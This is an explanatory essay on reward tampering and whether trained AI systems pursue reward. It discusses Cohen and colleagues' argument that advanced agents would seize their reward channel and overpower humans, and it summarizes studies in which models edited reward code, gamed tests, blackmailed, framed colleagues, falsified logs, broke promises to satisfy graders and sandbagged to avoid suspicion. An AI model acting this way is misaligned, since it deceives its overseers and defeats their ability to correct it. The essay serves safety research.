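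The second definition compares two versions of the system, so nobody has to guess what the user would have become, but it still can't separate good influence from bad. It would count the system that chooses the order of maths exercises as exploiting its pupils, since that system would choose differently if the exercises taught them nothing.

To test the idea, Kasirzadeh and Evans had a recommender show simulated users 30 political posts each, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Each click earned the recommender a reward of 1. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the other sources. Based on social media research, they assumed that posts from the opposing side would harden users' views and make them more likely to click on their own side's posts, up to 75%. The recommender had data on how many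 posts it had shown from each source and how many the user had clicked, but not on the user's opinions.

With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence finding out their political leaning. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing posts, although they rarely clicked on these, and in the second half it mostly showed them left-wing posts, which they were now more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and used the same strategy on kinds of user that were not in its training. It gave centrists what they already liked. A crude alternative, which chose sources at random for the first ten posts and then stayed with the most successful one, earned a similar total. Tampering therefore brought little extra reward, but training still settled on it repeatedly.

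The researchers had built the polarizing effect into their simulated users, so the experiment provides little evidence about how real people respond. It does show that a standard learning algorithm can find and use such an effect from clicks alone.

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that a recommender that manipulates its users commits "transition tampering" rather than reward-function tampering, because the rule that turns clicks into reward never changes and the user is part of the environment that the rule scores. The distinction matters because some remedies for reward-function tampering require that the person's hidden preferences have no effect on what happens next in the environment. A recommender can't meet that requirement, since it learns from clicks that those preferences produce.

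Everitt and colleagues' proposed remedy for recommenders, a reward based on predicted clicks, does not have that requirement. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that someone who becomes interested in politics on their own would keep getting recommendations based on an outdated model. To update the model safely, designers would have to know which changes in taste the system had caused, and the no-influence comparison has the same problem.

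Evidence from real platforms is suggestive at best. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2023 that companies have had to push angry posts and clickbait down their rankings, which fits the idea that recommenders learned to exploit such content. Network effects and the supply of this content could explain some of the pattern. Outside researchers can rarely check, because the systems are proprietary. Twitter had published parts of its algorithm but not the model weights, which an audit for manipulation would most need.

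Researchers can measure how much an AI changes people's opinions, but people still have to judge whether the change was legitimate. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites work by Shen and colleagues, who found that AI agents with hidden incentives produced measurable short-term shifts in users' beliefs during everyday conversations about advice.

Carroll and Chan's team suggest asking users. A platform could ask people how much time they would like to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. Someone who wants to learn mathematics would probably say yes both times, which is good evidence that the influence was welcome. Bob and Diana would each say no before and yes after, so their answers would not settle either case. The platform also has a reason to disregard some answers, since it loses money when it helps people spend less time on it.

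## The reward signal or the person's satisfaction: what an agent could learn to pursue

Even when nobody has deceived or charmed an evaluator, her ratings may not teach an agent what she wants, because they fit many goals. If the star that earns reward in a video game is always at the right edge of the screen, "reach the star" and "go right" earn the same rewards, and an agent may learn either goal. Likewise, whenever the household robot honestly earned a thumbs-up, the kitchen was clean, the owner believed it was clean, she was pleased, she pressed the button, and the robot's memory recorded a 1. The robot could have learned to pursue any of these outcomes.

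### Seven targets along the reward channel

The table runs from the robot's memory back to the kitchen. Goals close to the agent's input, such as the stored number, are called proximal targets, and goals further back are called distal targets.

| Target | What would maximize it | If the robot deceives or drugs the owner | If somebody replaces her, or she dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number in memory | Writing in the highest number and guarding the computer | No direct gain, though she may interfere less | No loss |
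| The press of the button | A motor that presses it | More presses, but a motor is more reliable | No loss |
| Her stated verdict | Good work, lies or threats | More praise | A replacement's praise may count; her death ends hers |
| Her belief that the work is good | Good work or a convincing lie | The belief without the work | A gullible replacement may count; her death ends her beliefs |
| Her satisfaction | Good work, false good news or a euphoric drug | Satisfaction without the work | A replacement who is easier to please may count; her death ends her satisfaction |
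| The judgement she would reach if informed and left alone | Whatever she would approve of | No gain | The standard outlives her, though she would condemn a killing |
| The state of the kitchen | Cleaning, and keeping crumbs away | No gain | The kitchen stays clean |

The robot can threaten its owner into pressing the button or saying that the floor is spotless, but threats can't make her believe it, and they don't work for any target further down the table. Lies can make her believe it and feel satisfied, but they don't help the robot achieve the last two targets.

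Her ratings also don't settle whose verdict or satisfaction the robot should pursue. If only she has ever held the remote, the data fit "please my owner" and "please whoever holds the remote" equally well. A robot that learned the second goal could gain by giving the remote to someone easier to please.

An agent whose target is further from the reward signal does not always treat its owner better. A robot that cares only about the kitchen has no reason to fool her, but it might lock her out because she drops crumbs. Pursuing her informed and undisturbed judgement would rule this out, since she would object to being locked out. But the robot would have to work out what she would have thought without its influence, and nobody has found a satisfactory general definition of that.

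### What changes when the target is satisfaction

A robot that pursues button presses should try to control the button. If it pursues its owner's satisfaction instead, a motor that presses the button is useless to it, because pressing the button doesn't change how she feels. The robot also loses its reason to replace her with a machine, which Dewey expected a reward learner to do.

An agent that pursues the person's satisfaction still has a motive to change her, since a drug, lower standards or false reports about the house would also make her more satisfied. Hibbard's proposal to reward smiles has the same weakness.

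Designers already model people as something an agent can adjust. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (2024) models an AI that encourages a person to keep working towards a goal. The person discounts later rewards by a factor γₕ. At each step the AI observes her state and previous action, then intervenes on γₕ, intervenes on her reward, or does nothing. It might change γₕ by guiding her to imagine a future event as if it were happening now, or change her reward by offering a badge. The AI gets a positive reward when she reaches the goal, a negative one when she quits the programme, and a small penalty for each intervention.

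This system is meant to change the person, and its reward depends mainly on whether she gets where she was going. If the designers rewarded it for her reported satisfaction instead, the same kinds of action could earn reward by making her easier to satisfy.

### The box that shows how good the world is

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne consider an idealized agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. They conclude that the agent can never separate a message, such as a reward, from what the message is about. People may give a large reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory, but the agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that".

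Cohen explained the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be, with a number between 0 and 1. The number is always right, which rules out a careless evaluator or a badly written reward function as the cause of any problem that follows. The designers point a camera at the box, software reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

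Designers could skip the box and tell the agent to make the world better. Cohen sees no clear way to turn that instruction into a program for choosing actions, though he does not claim it is impossible. Language models now follow written instructions, but companies train them to do so partly with rewards based on people's ratings, so we still need to ask what the models learned from those rewards.

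Two hypotheses explain all the rewards the agent has received so far:

- **Distal model:** the reward equals the number on the box.
- **Proximal model:** the reward equals the number the camera sees.

Suppose the agent begins 90% confident in the distal model. After 10,000 ordinary readings it should still be 90% confident, because both models predicted each reading equally well. Then someone holds a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.6. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal model predicts 1. The computer delivers 1, so the agent should drop the distal model.

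The agent is not mistaken, because the computer does turn whatever the camera sees into reward. The designers only intended the distal model to be true. Other proximal models are possible, such as one in which the reward is the number sent down the wire after the software reads the image.

### Six assumptions and a conclusion

In the interview, Cohen described the assumptions roughly as follows:

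1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person could.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start out regarding the distal model as far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Experiments to tell the models apart cost it little.
5. If an agent has a rich enough range of actions, some course of action probably lets it take over the world, and a sufficiently advanced agent would probably find it.
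6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in a game that it is possible to win.

Under assumptions 1 to 4, the agent considers both models, tests them and finds that the proximal one is right. It then has a reason to control what the camera sees. The last two assumptions are about whether people could stop it.

Cohen argues that the agent would keep using energy to protect its reward, even if its only aim were to keep its card undisturbed. If it could cut the chance of ever losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million, it would do so, because nothing in its objective penalizes using energy. For example, it might build defences against comets. People need some of that energy to grow food, and by assumption 6 they would lose the competition for it.

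The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a public summary of the paper, describes a version that involves a person. An agent gets reward when its camera detects a smiling human, so it glues a photograph of one over the lens. The summary compares the agent to a heroin addict, except that the photograph does not impair its thinking, so it can still plan well enough to eliminate anyone who might take the photograph down. Cohen and Hutter wrote, in an article The Decoder republished in October 2022, that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

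An interviewer asked why the agent would not just change the reward in its own memory, which sounds easier than taking over the world. Cohen answered that people would notice and switch it off, so it would also need to control the computer's surroundings. He added that once its rewards were almost certain, opening up its own computer would be a needless risk, like attempting brain surgery on oneself.

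### Why punishing interventions does not refute the proximal model

Designers might try to teach the agent that cards in front of the camera don't count. During training they could hold up cards themselves and press a button that cancels the reward.

| Situation | Box shows | Camera sees | Cancel button | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reading | 0.6 | 0.6 | Not pressed | 0.6 |
| Card that the designers notice | 0.6 | 1 | Pressed | 0 |
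| Card that nobody notices | 0.6 | 1 | Not pressed | 1 |

Cohen points out that the proximal model needs only a small amendment to fit this training. The amended model predicts that the reward equals the number the camera sees, or 0 if someone presses the button, which is correct in all three rows. The distal model wrongly predicts 0.6 in the last row, but the designers can't use that row to teach the agent, because they cancel the reward only when they notice the card. A rational agent that learned the amended model would cover the camera and keep people away from the button.

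The designers could type in the correct 0.6 by hand whenever they noticed a card. The agent could then conclude that its reward is whatever number it finally receives, including one typed by a person. Every correction reaches the agent through the reward channel, so the designers can't use one to show the agent that the channel doesn't matter. An owner who punishes her robot whenever she finds dust under the rug has the same problem, since "don't hide dust" and "don't let her find dust" fit her ratings equally well.

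Cohen does see some promise in the approach. Each exception complicates the proximal model but not the distal one. With enough exceptions, an agent that prefers simple explanations might never seriously consider the proximal model. He would like people to find out whether such approaches are reasonable.

### Whether the learner favours the intended goal

Cohen's third assumption fails for a chess program. "I get reward when I win at chess" is far simpler than a model involving a planet, a computer that simulates chess and a physical signal that someone could interfere with. He expects a rational chess agent to assume the simple model without testing it. The assumption becomes more plausible for agents that do broad work in the world. If an agent already needs to understand cameras and computers to do its job, the hypothesis that its reward is what the camera records adds little complexity.

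Which goal a neural network learns may have little to do with how long the goal takes to describe, because training changes the network gradually and may reach some goals more easily than others. A forum post, *How can reward be unnecessary as a ground-truth signal about alignment*, also argues that a reward doesn't have to be a message about what the trainer values. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs rewards it when its front paws first leave the floor because this helps the dog learn to stand, even though she doesn't care about slightly raised paws.

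This weakens the inference that an agent that receives rewards will try to work out what they mean. Alex Turner goes further in *Reward is not the optimization target*, arguing that training does not automatically produce an agent that chooses reward over the task. Cohen answers that some tasks force an agent to work out its goal as it goes. He imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to spend its first few attempts at each game finding out what counts as success, and it can learn this only from something it observes, such as the score. Cohen counts whatever observation the agent treats as evidence about its goal as the reward, and the agent can interfere with that observation.

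He extends this to a chat assistant that has become certain that its goal is to hear people say things like "perfect, that's great". The assistant might never think about a number in a computer, but it could still interfere with what its microphone picks up. A huge bias towards a particular goal therefore protects the evaluator only if that goal comes early enough in the reward channel.

Critics of the paper object that an agent can understand where reward comes from without adopting it as a goal. A monk may correctly predict that a narcotic would feel better than any meditation, and refuse it because it would change what he cares about. Cohen replied that the agent's deeper reason for seeking reward doesn't matter, just as we don't need to know why Edward Snowden wants to enter the White House to predict what would happen if he tried. But this reply assumes that the agent seeks reward, which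 is the point in dispute, since the monk isn't trying to get the narcotic.

Cohen's argument is stronger for video games, where a successful player must attend to the score. Even there, a person who loves games may want a high score but have no interest in one obtained by cheating. She maximizes the score she would have had without interference, which resembles the owner's undisturbed judgement in the table. A record of honest games can't distinguish this goal from maximizing the displayed score. The argument therefore shows that advanced agents *could* learn the proximal goal from the same data, but showing that they *would* requires a further claim about how learners choose between goals that fit the data equally well.

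### Whether the agent would experiment

An agent that takes both models seriously still has to find an experiment worthwhile. Suppose honest work earns it 0.6 a day, the test takes one day and earns nothing, and control of the camera would earn it 1 on every later day without anyone stopping it. If the agent has N days left and gives the proximal model a probability of c, the test pays when

0.4c(N − 1) > 0.6

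With 1,000 days left, the test is worth running if c is above about 0.15%, but with five days left, c would have to exceed 37.5%. Short planning horizons therefore undermine assumption 4, as Cohen acknowledges.

The same numbers allow a rough estimate of how strongly an agent would have to favor the distal model to skip the test. If the agent weighs explanations by length, as AIXI does, each extra bit halves a model's weight. The agent with 1,000 days would then skip the test if the proximal model were ten bits longer than the distal one, and an agent with a million years would skip it if the difference were 28 bits. The required difference grows by only one bit each time the horizon doubles, which is encouraging for Cohen's idea of making the proximal model more complicated. But nobody knows how to measure these lengths inside a neural network, and the proximal model, "reward is whatever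 arrives", may have one of the shortest descriptions available.

Some agents would have trouble running the experiment. A chess program has about 20 opening moves to choose from, and it is hard to see how it could use any of them to find out whether people control its reward. An assistant that can send emails or run programs has far more ways to test this. It might not need to experiment if it has read a description of how its designers train it.

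Cohen doesn't think rational experimentation is inevitable either, since he has designed an agent that lacks it. But he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that do experiment unless someone makes a special effort to prevent it.

### Whether intervention would succeed

Until a takeover is feasible, an agent that pursues reward may behave well, as the clumsy robot did. The essay *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* compares such an agent to a hungry dog. A hungry dog is more eager than a full one to do what the trainer asks, but less helpful if the trainer can't see it or someone has spilled a bag of food nearby.

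Cohen doubts that his argument applies to agents that are only moderately advanced. If an agent covers its camera but can't defend itself, people will turn it off, and it will lose its future rewards. But this reasoning applies only to interference that people recognize. The owner of the household robot does not turn it off for complimenting her, so a weak agent with a person in its reward channel may have ways to interfere without being turned off that an agent with only a camera does not.

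Cohen's interviewers suggested that other capable AIs might keep such an agent in check. He replied that if those AIs also wanted to control their rewards, the most advanced agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. He expects two equally matched agents to cooperate too, because a defence against comets would protect both. Giving one AI the goal of thwarting another seems unstable to him. He compares it to two people shooting basketballs at the same hoop from opposite sides, hoping the balls will collide every time.

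This assumes that the weaker AIs would believe the offer. An overseer that gets reliable reward for reporting misbehaviour might prefer that to a promise from an agent it can't control. Cohen's remarks also suggest that people would keep some leverage if two rival AIs could act only by showing text to humans, because the one that lost people's trust would lose most of its power. One interviewer added that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen agreed that taking over the world is hard, but still considered the paper's outcome likely in practice. He thought it possible, but not particularly likely, that agents of the necessary ability were 80 years away.

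### The paper's ways out

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne discuss five approaches that might avoid the problem and their biggest concerns about each. One is myopia, which limits the agent to near-term rewards. Cohen explained the others in the interview.

A risk-averse agent keeps many models that fit its past observations reasonably well, and judges each plan by the model that predicts the worst result for it. For a plan as novel as covering the camera, some model will predict disaster, so the agent leaves the camera alone. When every option looks bad, it asks a human mentor to act in its place. In Cohen's idealized design, the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and he expects it to do better. The theory is much more developed than the practice, but Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes independently built a neural-network version called RAMBO. One network is trained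 to maximize reward, while a model of the environment is trained to minimize it and still fit the past data.

In imitation learning, the agent predicts what a person would do and does that. No human has taken over the world, so an imitator that did so would be making a gross error. Cohen would prefer everyone to go no further than imitation learning, but he doubts they will, because people will want systems that surpass humans.

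**Inverse reinforcement learning.** The agent watches people act, infers what they were trying to achieve and pursues that. A similar ambiguity arises here, because a person's actions served her own purposes but also caused a record of human-like actions to enter the agent's computer. An agent that concluded her goal was to produce that record would seize the computer to keep producing such records. Cohen thinks a learner might find this interpretation less plausible from the start than the proximal model of reward.

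In quantilization, the agent imitates a person but picks only from the highest-reward portion of what that person might do, such as the top 10%. A stricter cutoff makes the agent more useful but also magnifies errors in the imitation. Suppose the imitator can't rule out some bizarre action that no person would ever take, and gives it a probability of one in a million. If the agent picks from the top trillionth and the bizarre action promises the most reward, the agent will take it every time, because the action's probability is a million times larger than the slice. Cohen suggests an imitator that gives no probability to actions it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations instead.

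### When ratings mix means with ends

An evaluator's ratings can mislead an agent about what she wants even when they reflect her real opinion and nobody has tampered with them. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may love vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them only as a means to health. Her choice looks the same in both cases. But if she loves vegetables, her AI assistant should cook them more often, and if she doesn't, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

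Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove that a small confusion between the two can ruin an agent's behaviour. They write r for the reward a person gets from a state for its own sake, and V* for the state's value, which includes the rewards she expects to follow from it. A learned reward r̂ conflates the two if, after shifting and rescaling,

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV*

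where β, the degree of conflation, is above 0 and at most 1.

Their example has three states, which one can picture as a household that occasionally holds parties. Ordinary days are worth 0. Preparing for a party is unpleasant and worth −1. The party is worth a large number M, and ordinary life then resumes, usually for a long time. Suppose M is 100 and ordinary life lasts 100 days on average before the next preparations. The average cycle then takes 102 days and totals 99, or about 0.97 a day.

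Now suppose the learned reward gives 5 for a day of preparation, because the owner was glad to see it happening. An agent that keeps the house in preparation forever collects 5 a day, while one that lets the parties happen averages (100 + 5)/102, or about 1.03 a day. The agent therefore chooses endless preparation, which gives the owner −1 a day, the worst possible average. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however slight, this happens once M is large enough and parties are rare enough.

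A common way of learning rewards can produce this confusion. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues popularized training a reward model on people's choices between short clips of behaviour. The standard method assumes that people choose by adding up the rewards within each clip. Marklund and colleagues assume that people also consider the situation in which each clip ends. If each comparison covers one step from the same starting point, and there are enough comparisons, the learned reward matches V* apart from a constant. In the party example, the agent then prepares endlessly whenever M exceeds about 1.01, so this happens even when the party's benefit only slightly outweighs the burden of preparing for it. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

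The theorems about bad behaviour cover only this three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say that real learned rewards are unlikely to fit their definition of conflation exactly. They expect problems when the best states are hard to revisit and the agent can stay in states that people value mainly for what they lead to. A household robot that learned from its owner's approval of tidying, list-making and shopping could keep her preparing for a party that never happens, without lying to her or touching the button.

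## Do trained systems pursue reward at all?

The agent that prepares endlessly for a party does so because it maximizes the reward it has learned. The argument about manipulated evaluators similarly assumes, as its first premise, that the agent optimizes the reward it will receive. Alex Turner disputed this assumption in his 2022 essay, arguing that reward is a signal that changes a learner during training, and that the changed learner need not want it.

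### How a reward changes a network

Turner's essay is mainly about policy-gradient methods, a family of training procedures that developers also use on language models. Suppose a neural network supplies the household robot's policy, and the robot picks each action at random according to the policy's probabilities. When the reward arrives, the training procedure compares it with the reward the robot usually gets. After a better reward than usual, the procedure adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the same action becomes more likely in similar situations. After a worse one, it makes the action less likely. In symbols, the change in the weights θ is

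Δθ = α (r − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

where r is the reward, b is the usual reward and α is a small number that sets the size of the step. The last term is the direction in which to move the weights to make action a more likely in state s.

The reward only decides how far the weights move and whether they move towards or away from the action. The network need not receive it as an input, and nothing in the formula gives the network the aim of making r large. The action a is always one that the robot took, so a robot that has never seized its owner's records gets no reinforcement for seizing them, however many thumbs-up presses the threat would have brought. If it has a one-in-a-million chance of trying each day, there is only about a 0.1% chance that it has tried after 1,000 days.

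Turner imagines a trainer who presses a button whenever an AI puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the network was doing at the time, such as spotting rubbish and reaching for it. Later the AI works out that the button causes these changes. Turner asks why it would then seize the button, since pressing it would only make the AI more inclined to press buttons and less inclined to deal with rubbish. Textbook proofs that reinforcement learning finds the highest-reward policy don't settle the matter, because they typically assume that the learner keeps trying every action, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself.

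Byrnes's method for wiring an AI to a button is compatible with this, because the designers first let the agent experience a few presses. Turner likewise advises keeping the button out of reach until the AI understands what pressing it would do.

However, all of the robot's behaviour depends on the same weights, so an update after one action also changes what the robot does in situations it has never met. A robot rewarded for wiping tables will probably wipe shelves too. Similarly, a robot that has never been rewarded for tampering may still tamper, and if it does and the reward is high, the same formula makes it more likely to tamper again.

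### Selection, representation and wanting

Arguments about whether AI systems pursue reward often run together three claims:

1. Training selects for behaviour that scores well.
2. The system represents its grader (the program, model or person that scores it) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.
3. The system wants the score, and would give up the task to get it.

A system can score well without representing a grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) mention a program that was supposed to detect pneumonia in X-rays and instead learned to recognize which hospital had taken them (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). A person can also represent a grader without wanting the score. A learner driver may check her mirrors with exaggerated care because she knows what the examiner looks for, but she wants the licence, not the score.

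Turner accepts that training selects for high scores but disputes that trained systems therefore want them. Evolution selected our ancestors for the number of their descendants, yet few people organize their lives around having as many as possible. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever always accompanies it, like the right edge of the screen in the star game, so we can't infer from selection alone which of the two the agent will pursue.

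Cohen answers the comparison with evolution in his Hear This Idea interview. He considers evolution a slow and crude optimizer that has not had time to adapt people to a world with sperm banks. It can act only on lives that people actually lead. A training algorithm with a model of the world, he says, could predict sperm banks and adjust the agent's behaviour before the agent encountered one. He also asks how a system could collect far more reward than any person could if it were not trying to.

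Cohen's reply is strong for agents that learn from imagined experience. A robot could threaten its owner in simulation, receive a simulated thumbs-up and have the threat reinforced without ever making one in reality. The reply is weaker for a network that learns only from what it has done. Chess programs, which Cohen treats as an exception, win more games than any person without needing a concept of reward.

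Agents that plan with an explicit model of reward are a further exception to Turner's argument. AIXI needs no history of successful threats, because it calculates which actions will bring the most reward and takes them. Turner accepts this about AIXI but doubts that real systems become more like it as they improve. He suspects the deciding factor is how much of an agent's computation goes into searching through plans while it acts. Many planning programs also judge imagined positions with a learned estimate, which may not reflect the reward that tampering would bring.

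Another part of Turner's case is weaker for language models. In 2022 he argued that an agent early in training had no more reason to think about reward than about the colour of the walls. He later conceded that he had overlooked pretraining, in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. By the time reinforcement learning starts, the model has read about graders, rewards and AI systems that pursue reward. If it thinks about its grader and then scores well, the training update can strengthen that way of thinking.

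Training on varied tasks may further strengthen thoughts about the grader, because working out what the grader wants helps with nearly every task, while looking for rubbish helps only with tasks that involve rubbish. Turner noted this possibility in 2022, and Højmark's team expect longer reinforcement learning to make models more likely to discover this strategy.

### From flattery to editing the reward code

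Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early test of whether a language model would tamper with its reward. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), they trained a model on a series of tasks with exploitable flaws. It could score well on the first by agreeing with a user's politics, and on later ones by altering a checklist that recorded its own work. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward, without training it on that task. It rewrote the code in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials.

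Turner takes the low rate as support for his view, since the model could edit its reward code and almost never did. But the few cases where it did show that the gap in the mechanism is real, because the model had never been rewarded for such edits. The experiment is weak evidence about whether the model was pursuing reward, since a model that had learned to alter checklists might alter a similar-looking file without any interest in its score.

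The researchers had planted the flaws in that experiment. Researchers have since often found models exploiting flaws in ordinary training on coding tasks. In late 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also pretended to share their trainers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers told the models during training that cheating was acceptable, the models still cheated but did not become more broadly misaligned.

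Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result with the openly available model Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that an honest solution would fail, and hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so nearly 100% of the time. The researchers then tested them in unrelated situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that would detect misaligned AI. In another, it could frame a human trader for breaking the law to get the firm to give AI a larger role. Models that had learned to cheat scored higher for misalignment than models trained on a version without the loopholes, unless the training instructions had called cheating acceptable.

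The two groups of cheating models earned their reward in much the same way but turned out differently. This fits Turner's account, in which the effect of a reward depends on what the network was doing when the reward arrived. It also means that rewarding a bad shortcut can cause harm even if the model never comes to want its score, since blackmail and framing a colleague do not help a model pass a coding test. The instructions may not be a dependable remedy, as Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from them in the models they tested.

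They also tried to change the model's beliefs before training by having it read about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model came to speak well of cheating and defended that view when challenged. After learning to cheat, however, it scored higher on misalignment (0.37 to 0.55 across runs) than models that had not read the documents (0.25 to 0.36). A model's stated opinion of a reward is therefore a poor guide to what the reward will teach it.

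### Models that think about who is grading them

Until 2026 most evidence that models represent their graders came from individual transcripts. In March 2026 researchers at OpenAI, working with Apollo Research, an organization that studies deceptive AI, published measurements from the training of the o3 model. They counted how often the model's written reasoning mentioned grading or oversight that the task did not describe, which they call "metagaming". Metagaming became more common during training in tests of both ability and alignment. The share of alignment tests in which the model remarked that someone was testing its alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no alignment tasks.

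Longer reasoning does not explain the rise. In a task that tempted the model to falsify safety logs, mentions of oversight increased while the length of its reasoning stayed about the same. In another test, thoughts about evaluation became more common over training when the researchers told the model that a high score would stop its deployment, but not when they told it that a low score would.

Later training, which included alignment training, had mixed effects. Between the end of the capabilities stage and the released model, metagaming in the log task fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and falsification and other misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest or had learned not to write such thoughts down. But in the test where a high score blocked deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned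 actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

These figures are good evidence that the model represents its graders but weak evidence about its motives, as OpenAI acknowledges, because reading the model's reasoning does not reveal why it misbehaved. In the same period, the model rarely succeeded in cheating during training, and the researchers found no sign of a generally malicious character in tests borrowed from MacDiarmid's study. Thinking about graders and learning to cheat can therefore increase separately.

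A model can also represent its grader without writing about it. In June 2026 Anthropic described testing a version of its Claude Mythos 5 model with a tool that translates a network's internal activity into sentences. Signs that the model was aware of a grader increased during training, mainly in coding tasks where researchers had seen a high risk of models exploiting the grader. In those tasks, part of the reward came from another AI model that judged the first one's behavior.

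The researchers then suppressed the internal patterns associated with being graded. The model became less likely to call attention to its own good conduct, to flag minor decisions as judgement calls and to announce that it was following instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell, but the code itself changed little.

That is causal evidence that a representation of the grader affected the model's behaviour, although it mostly affected how the model presented its work. Anthropic saw little grader awareness when its staff used the model for real work, and no large increase in misaligned behaviour when it suppressed the awareness. It did not test whether strengthening the awareness would increase cheating. The company was also assessing its own product.

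### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, also from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether a model would follow its grader's preferences over its users'. When the grader rewards what the user wants, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the user. To distinguish them, the researchers trained two copies of a model on opposite sets of invented documents. One copy read that OpenAI's automatic grader preferred one style of Python code and that users preferred another. The other copy read the reverse. If each copy followed the grader's supposed preference, its beliefs about the grader were affecting its choices.

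An earlier version of the method changed only the model's belief about the grader. It failed because a model that read that graders liked a certain style sometimes concluded that users must like it too, so it could adopt the style to please users. Making the two preferences conflict removes this explanation.

The researchers checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and it mostly identified the right target. The exception was the model trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader in three of four sets of tasks, perhaps because the original model already did.

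They then examined four stages of o3's capabilities training, before any safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Its preferences among those three changed comparatively little.

Code style is harmless, so they also tested honesty. In one task, a supervisor makes the model promise not to use a certain editing tool, and breaking the promise is the way to finish the job. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

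| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the job finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

For code style, the researchers measure gaps in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because rates near 0% or 100% have little room to move. On that scale, the gap in the table grows from about 0.75 to about 4.2. A second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports, showed the same pattern. In one hand-picked transcript, the late model predicted that the grader would fail an honest answer, promised never to use the tool, and then used it.

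Training that rewarded cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, had trained two models that learned to pass coding tasks by changing the test files. In the gridworld's terms, this is reward-function tampering, because the tests decided the reward. It also fits Turner's mechanism, since training rewarded the tampering once the models had discovered it. After this training, gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred code style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2. The documents about code style never mentioned test files, so at least gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

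The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked, so a model that showed no effect might still be following its grader. Training a model on thousands of invented documents may also change more than the intended belief. Even so, a flaw in the documents does not easily explain the growing gap between the early and late stages, because the documents were the same for both.

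### Whether the score is the goal

Højmark and colleagues call a model "reward-seeking" to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. Their definition deliberately covers two motives. A terminal reward-seeker seeks approval for its own sake, while an instrumental one seeks it as a means to another goal, such as stopping its trainers from changing it.

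Turner has proposed a stricter test. Across many kinds of task, a system would have to choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward more than 70% of the time. It would have to learn this through ordinary reinforcement learning, without anyone telling it to maximize reward. It would also have to interfere with the reward process, for example by tampering with the code or deceiving whoever assigns the reward. He now thinks such systems are more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that they won't arise spontaneously.

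The promise experiment comes close to the choice Turner describes. When the late o3 model believed that the grader rewarded honesty and that OpenAI's leadership wanted the job finished, it kept its promise and gave up the job 91% of the time. But an honest model would also keep its promise, and the model did not try to interfere with its grader. Under the opposite belief, it broke its promise 87% of the time, but this result is no clearer because the grader's supposed preference and the task both favored breaking it.

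Other cases look more like pursuit of the score but still have several possible explanations. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had concealed code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. A model in Anthropic's Claude Mythos series obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect one might look suspicious. A system pursuing only the score on that task would have handed in the perfect solution, so this model seems to have also been avoiding detection.

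Statements about reward in a model's reasoning don't settle whether it pursues reward. Turner points out that a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might be speaking loosely about doing well, repeating what it has read about AI, describing a step towards some other goal, or expressing a real desire for reward.

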